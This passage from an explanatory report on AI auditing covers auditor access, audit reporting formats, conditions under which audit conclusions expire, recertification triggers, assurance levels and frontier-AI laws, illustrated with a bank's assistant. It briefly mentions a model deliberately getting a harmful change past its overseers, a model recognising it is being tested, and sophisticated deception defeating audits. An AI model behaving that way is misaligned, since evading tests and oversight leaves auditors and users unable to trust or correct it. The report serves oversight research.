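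The reviewers also looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases undermine the premise that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilled saboteurs, though as accidents they don't prove that a model could deliberately get a harmful change past its overseers. Further testing of Gemini's stealth would not make the premise sounder.

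Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each one with its rationale, the assumption behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. The record matters most when someone dismisses a doubt, because later readers can check why. One of the bank's cards might record that the API copy can't see customers' accounts, that this could affect every question about a payment, and that the paired test measured the effect. If the bank later changed how the app looks up payments, a reader of the card would know that the doubt needed to be examined again.

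### How much access an auditor needs

The bank's auditor can't check every assumption by asking questions, and auditors disagree about how much more access they need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a system accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs matter, and can't study a filter separately from the model behind it.

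White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. They can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that its developer had suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing for sycophancy, such as whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. Finding no trace of a user's politics anywhere in the model's internal activity would be stronger evidence that it won't do this than finding no sign of it in the model's answers to many questions.

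They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, source code, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

Cen and Alur take black-box access as the minimum and add only what a particular audit requires. They argue that full access to how a company builds its system is often unnecessary and puts trade secrets and private data at risk. Training data alone can't determine how a system behaves, because the same data can produce very different models. For New York's hiring law, which concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, they see no clear need for more than query access if the auditor has a suitable sample of applicants.

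The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is "not always sufficient" and that it can't reveal a developer's intentions. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the audit is meant to establish. An auditor can estimate the rate of a common error by asking the model enough questions. It is much harder to support a claim that the model has no hidden dangerous ability that way, and Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument about such claims.

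Neither position puts much emphasis on the link between the tested object and the product, and the weights are often the wrong thing to request when checking that link. The bank's auditor could study the model's weights for a month without learning that the app switches to another model at busy times.

| Access | Linking assumptions it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the API | Enough questions; reliable scoring | Whether the app behaves the same way |
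| Questions through the app | The API copy and the app fail equally often | Why they differ; rare failures |
| Token probabilities | The endpoint has not changed since the test | Whether a change matters to customers |
| Weights and internal activity | Testers drew out the model's full ability; it did not recognise the test | Whether customers get these weights, and what surrounds them |
| Records, settings and staff | The list of configurations is complete; test questions match real ones | Whether the records are accurate; how the system behaves |

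To test the bank's claim, an auditor would find it more useful to ask questions through the app and have access to the routing records than to have the weights. An auditor assessing whether a thief could misuse the model would need the weights far more than the routing records.

Developers can give auditors deeper access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers, or work on its premises under confidentiality agreements. Deeper access makes an audit more expensive. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a light audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that one relying mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements costs $1 million or more.

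### Reporting what was tested

Readers can judge an audit's assumptions only if the report includes them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary of who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The entry on what they evaluated would show, for example, whether they tested a model alone or with the software around it. The entry on access would show whether safeguards were switched on.

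Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025 against this template. Eighteen discussed limitations, but only 12 stated any assumptions and seven described the auditors' access and resources. The scoring covered only whether a report mentioned each item, not how good the evaluation was. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for reports to disclose access and resources.

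*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed checklist for reports on whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It requires developers to identify the versions they tested, state whether any was identical to the one they released, and specify which safeguards were active. A developer that tested only other versions gets full credit if it also estimates how their capabilities differ from the released model's. The checklist also calls for developers to state what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing.

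Both formats cover only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks from STREAM for clearly describing a poor test. STREAM's question about versions covers only the model and its safeguards, so a bank could answer it correctly without mentioning that the app looks up customers' accounts and the tested copy does not. The bank's auditor would have to add that difference to the report. STREAM accepts a brief description when a developer can't measure the gap between versions, but this auditor can report an estimate that the app's error rate is 1.2 percentage points higher, with a margin of about 1.2 points either way.

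## How to keep an audit's conclusions valid after a system changes

The bank's auditor estimated that 2.2% of the app's answers were materially wrong, and limited that estimate to the versions in service during a four-week test. If the bank replaces the main model in week five, the estimate still fairly describes the old app. But a customer who reads the report in week six can't tell that the estimate no longer applies to the app on their phone.

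### Conclusions that expire

A validity condition is a stated condition under which an audit's conclusion holds, and whose failure suspends the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which people reach the system. It should also define in advance which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new evaluation. The bank's report might list these conditions:

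- The main model is the snapshot that the auditor tested, and the fallback model answers no more than 0.5% of questions.
- The app's instructions and filters are the ones in service during the test.
- The app looks up customers' accounts in the same way.
- The users are personal customers writing in English in the mobile app.

If the bank opens the app to business customers, it breaks the last condition without changing any software. The conclusion is then suspended until the auditor reviews the change. The assistant may be just as accurate for businesses, but nobody has evidence either way.

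Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to make conclusions expire. With time-limited validity, a conclusion lapses on a fixed date. This is easy to run, but if the system changed on the second day of a six-month certificate, the certificate would stay in force for nearly six more months. It would also lapse on schedule even if nothing had changed. With live certification, someone keeps a current record of the supporting assumptions and flags or downgrades the certificate when one of them fails. This is more accurate, but only if someone notices the change, so it makes sense to use an expiry date as a backstop.

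Both ideas already exist in other fields. Organisations certified for information security have to maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company has to apply to amend its approval if it makes changes that take it outside the requirements. But AI systems change much more often than aircraft operators do, and sometimes gradually. Financial auditors also have thresholds for what counts as material, whereas Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification.

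For a claim about an average rate, an auditor can often work out a threshold for retesting from the claim itself. Suppose the bank had claimed only that fewer than 4% of answers were materially wrong. The top of the auditor's interval was about 3.5%, which leaves half a percentage point to spare. If the bank then sends 0.3% of questions to a new model, the rate can rise to no more than about 3.8%, even if the new model is always wrong. The auditor could accept that change without a test. A new main model would need one, because it would affect nearly every answer. This reasoning doesn't work for a rare, severe harm, because a model that answers only 0.3% of questions could still send a customer's savings to a fraudster.

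Users need a way to see whether a conclusion is still valid. They usually can't check its conditions themselves, since none of the seven developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored on this point disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. The tracker would change when the company's systems changed materially.

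### How often to check

If a change is equally likely to happen at any time, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between checks. That is six months with an annual check and 12 hours with a daily one. DeepSeek served ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in 19 months, about one every two months. If the releases had been evenly spaced, an annual test of deepseek-chat would have described the current model for at most about two months of the year.

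Testing everything daily would be impossible, and for much of a company it would be pointless. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to how quickly each element changes:

| What the auditor checks | When |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, release procedures, incident response, security | Periodically, for example once or twice a year |
| Training runs, further training, releases, incidents | Whenever one occurs |
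| API behaviour, configuration, patterns of use | Continuously, with automated alerts |

At the bank, the auditor might hold yearly interviews with the people who approve updates, rerun the paired questions whenever the main model changes, and have software compare the app's settings with the audited ones every hour. One lead auditor would have to put the results together, because a finding from one check can affect the others. For example, if the settings keep changing without an entry in the bank's change log, the auditor has a reason to hold the interviews early.

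Besides the speed of change, Brundage and colleagues would consider how much a change could affect risk, how uncertain the evidence is and how much assurance people need. Things that usually change slowly can also change suddenly, for instance if a company dissolves the committee that approves its releases. An annual schedule for reviewing governance therefore needs to allow for early reviews.

### The four assurance levels

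How long an audit's conclusions stay valid also depends on how deep the audit went. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors take on trust and which abstraction errors they can rule out. Cost estimates for the levels are very loose.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Abstraction errors it can rule out | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
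| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few, such as mistaking one model for the whole system | Configuration drift; riskier systems elsewhere; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Some configuration drift; some errors from looking only at the model | Problems in systems not sampled; undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
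| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, staff and relevant records | Most; the rest are few and well defined | Sophisticated deception; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Nearly all | Unknown methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

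Level 2 is the first level at which auditors check that the system they examined is the one the company has deployed. They would check this partly with statistical signatures of the model, which work much like the tests that compare two sets of answers and have the same weaknesses. A level 1 auditor can report that a conclusion holds for version X but has to take the company's word that customers are getting version X. Brundage and colleagues accept that level 1 conclusions do not stay valid for long.

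They list automatically downgrading certificates only at level 3, which they did not consider feasible when they wrote. At the lower levels, keeping an audit's conclusions valid may depend mostly on an expiry date and a duty on the company to report changes. Those measures should be enough for an honest company with good records, but they would give little protection against one that hides its changes.

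In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported early pilots of level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets. METR's reviews of Anthropic during 2026 resembled level 2 audits in that METR saw non-public material. But level 2 conclusions have to rest mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves, and METR based its review of Anthropic's misalignment claims on the company's own internal report, so that review arguably falls short of level 2.

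### Three kinds of trigger

Companies and regulators need a rule for deciding when a change is material. Abraham and Bucknall complain that current rules use phrases like "material change" and "substantial modification" without tying them to clear behavioural thresholds. They propose three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
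| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a dangerous ability that was not there before | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per answer or tokenizer (the software that splits text into units for the model) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

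Abraham and Bucknall stress that their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours should matter. Their combination of triggers is more useful, because one trigger can catch a change that another misses. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers, was a routine adjustment that no one would have thought to evaluate as a new model. A component trigger for routing would have recorded it. The compiler bug that made Claude discard its most probable next word would have been harder to catch this way, because compilers are not among the listed components, but a drift trigger might have caught it by detecting a change in Claude's answers.

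Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a provider runs a drift test every day and the test wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Users would soon learn to ignore a certificate that was suspended every three weeks for no reason. The provider could instead repeat the test on fresh answers after each alarm and act only if both tests agree:

365 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9 false alarms a year

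This makes the check slightly slower. If each test detects a real change 80% of the time, the pair will confirm it on the first day 64% of the time and within three days about 95% of the time. These figures assume the tests are independent, so they would be too optimistic if the same harmless quirk, such as a missing space, set off both.

A larger sample won't solve the problem, because it also makes trivial differences detectable. With 100,000 answers from each version, the bank could easily distinguish an error rate of 2.2% from one of 2.5%, a difference it may reasonably consider too small to matter. A trigger should therefore specify how large a change must be, as well as how sure the tester must be that it occurred. The proposal also limits the damage from false alarms by requiring only a documentation update, not suspension of the certificate, in response to drift, the noisiest of the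 three signals.

Providers can also game the triggers. Abraham and Bucknall think a provider might keep its scores steady on the reference questions while its system's behavior drifts on other questions. They suggest changing the reference questions regularly and giving private ones to qualified outsiders, though they don't think this would eliminate the problem.

A provider could also stay under a retest threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose the bank has to retest whenever an update raises the error rate by more than one percentage point, and it ships ten updates that each raise it by 0.8 points. The rate would go from 2.2% to 10.2% without requiring a retest. If the bank compared each update with the version the auditor tested, rather than with the previous version, the second update would require a retest.

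Outsiders can't check for drift if the provider's terms forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking for research or oversight, on conditions such as open methods and notice to the provider. The concern is real, at least for competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

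### What the laws attach to

It helps to know what a legal duty to evaluate or audit AI applies to and which changes require a new assessment. A duty that applies to a model may not require one when a company removes a filter, and a yearly duty may not require one when a company releases an update between assessments.

| Rules | Object of the duty | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Models with "systemic risk", and the provider's framework for managing that risk | A significant model update, the provider's own trigger points, or signs that the framework is failing; a framework assessment at least every 12 months |
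| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each frontier model | A new or "substantially modified" model for the report; a yearly review for the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two objects, plus the developer's compliance, which an independent auditor checks | The same for the framework and report; the audit repeats every year |

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security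 Chapter* page. The rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Code's safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", which could lead to abstraction errors, but it also tells providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. Providers must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before a significant update. Between these assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. The trigger points might depend on time, the amount of training, who has access to the model or what it can do.

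The Code also comes close to using validity conditions. A provider must reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Examples include serious incidents, near misses and safeguards that have become much less effective. So removing an important filter could trigger a review even if the weights stayed the same. But the provider does this review itself, and assessing the framework is not the same as retesting the product.

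The AI Act also has rules about substantially modifying someone else's model. The Commission's guidance gives an indicative threshold based on computing power, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that this mainly suits further training. Rewriting a system prompt takes almost no computing power but can greatly change how a system behaves.

The three American state laws share a design. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must have a framework covering all its frontier models and publish a transparency report before releasing each new or substantially modified model, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The National Law Review reports that the developer must also review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York has since rewritten its law to resemble California's, and the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, according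 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations, including later training). It does not define "substantially modified", but requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. A developer could plausibly decide that changing a filter or adding a tool does not modify the model at all. However, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which could apply if it removes a filter it committed to in the framework.

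Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, a date meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the State Assembly's analysis of that version.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits of large developers starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, any material deviations, and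 the developer's internal controls.

This audit examines a company's conduct, so the company could pass even if a model's test results are badly out of date. If a developer's framework counts only large changes as "substantially modified", the auditor can report that the developer followed the framework, and the law does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether that threshold is sensible. Changing a model does not bring the next audit forward. But the law could be more useful if a developer wrote good validity conditions into its framework, such as a promise to retest whenever it changes a filter, because an outsider would then check every year that it kept the promise.

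The bank can fall outside all three state laws because it has not trained a frontier model. It can then rewrite its assistant's instructions or add a new group of customers without triggering any duty under those laws. The same is true of the pharmacy and the maker of the talking bear. Other laws on banking, medicines or toys may apply to these businesses, but their customers would not learn from an audit under SB 315 whether last year's test results still hold.

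New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. But an incident report does not by itself suspend the earlier assessment that found the risk acceptable.

### Cost and delay

If a company had to repeat a three-week audit after each of fifty configuration changes a year, it would need 150 weeks of testing. This would cost $15 million at the low end of the estimate for level 1. The delay might do more harm than the cost. If someone finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, testing the repair for three weeks before releasing it leaves the weakness open for that time. The testing would also occupy safety engineers who could be looking for other weaknesses.

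This argument is good against treating all changes alike but weaker against validity conditions, which show which part of an audit a change affects. If the bank updates a filter, the auditor can rerun the 500 paired questions without repeating the staff interviews. The EU's Code similarly lets providers keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Most changes would need only a log entry, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to the rest.

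While an audit's conclusion is suspended, a company can still release a repair before testing it, as long as nobody cites the old result in the meantime. But if a bank's contracts require a valid certificate, every repair puts those contracts at risk, which gives the bank a reason to delay repairs. A short grace period, perhaps a week, would remove most of that incentive. The certificate would be marked provisional while the auditor tested the change.

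Exempting safety fixes altogether would be a mistake, because a company could call almost any update a safety fix, and real fixes can also do harm. For example, a new filter at the pharmacy might block every question containing the word "overdose", including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets.

Brundage and colleagues think that automation could lower costs over time, although auditors may spend the savings on more thorough tests as the stakes rise. They also argue that monitoring is in the company's own interest because it helps catch accidental faults. Anthropic's experience in 2025 supports this, since users noticed worse answers before the company's evaluations detected the problem. A bank that already checks its assistant every night for commercial reasons could share the results with its auditor at little extra cost.

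Some evidence takes too long to collect again after every update. If the model in the eight-week study of covert persuasion had been updated as often as deepseek-chat, it might have been replaced at about the time the researchers finished. Auditors can still use such a study, but they would need to state which version was tested and justify the assumption that later versions behave similarly.
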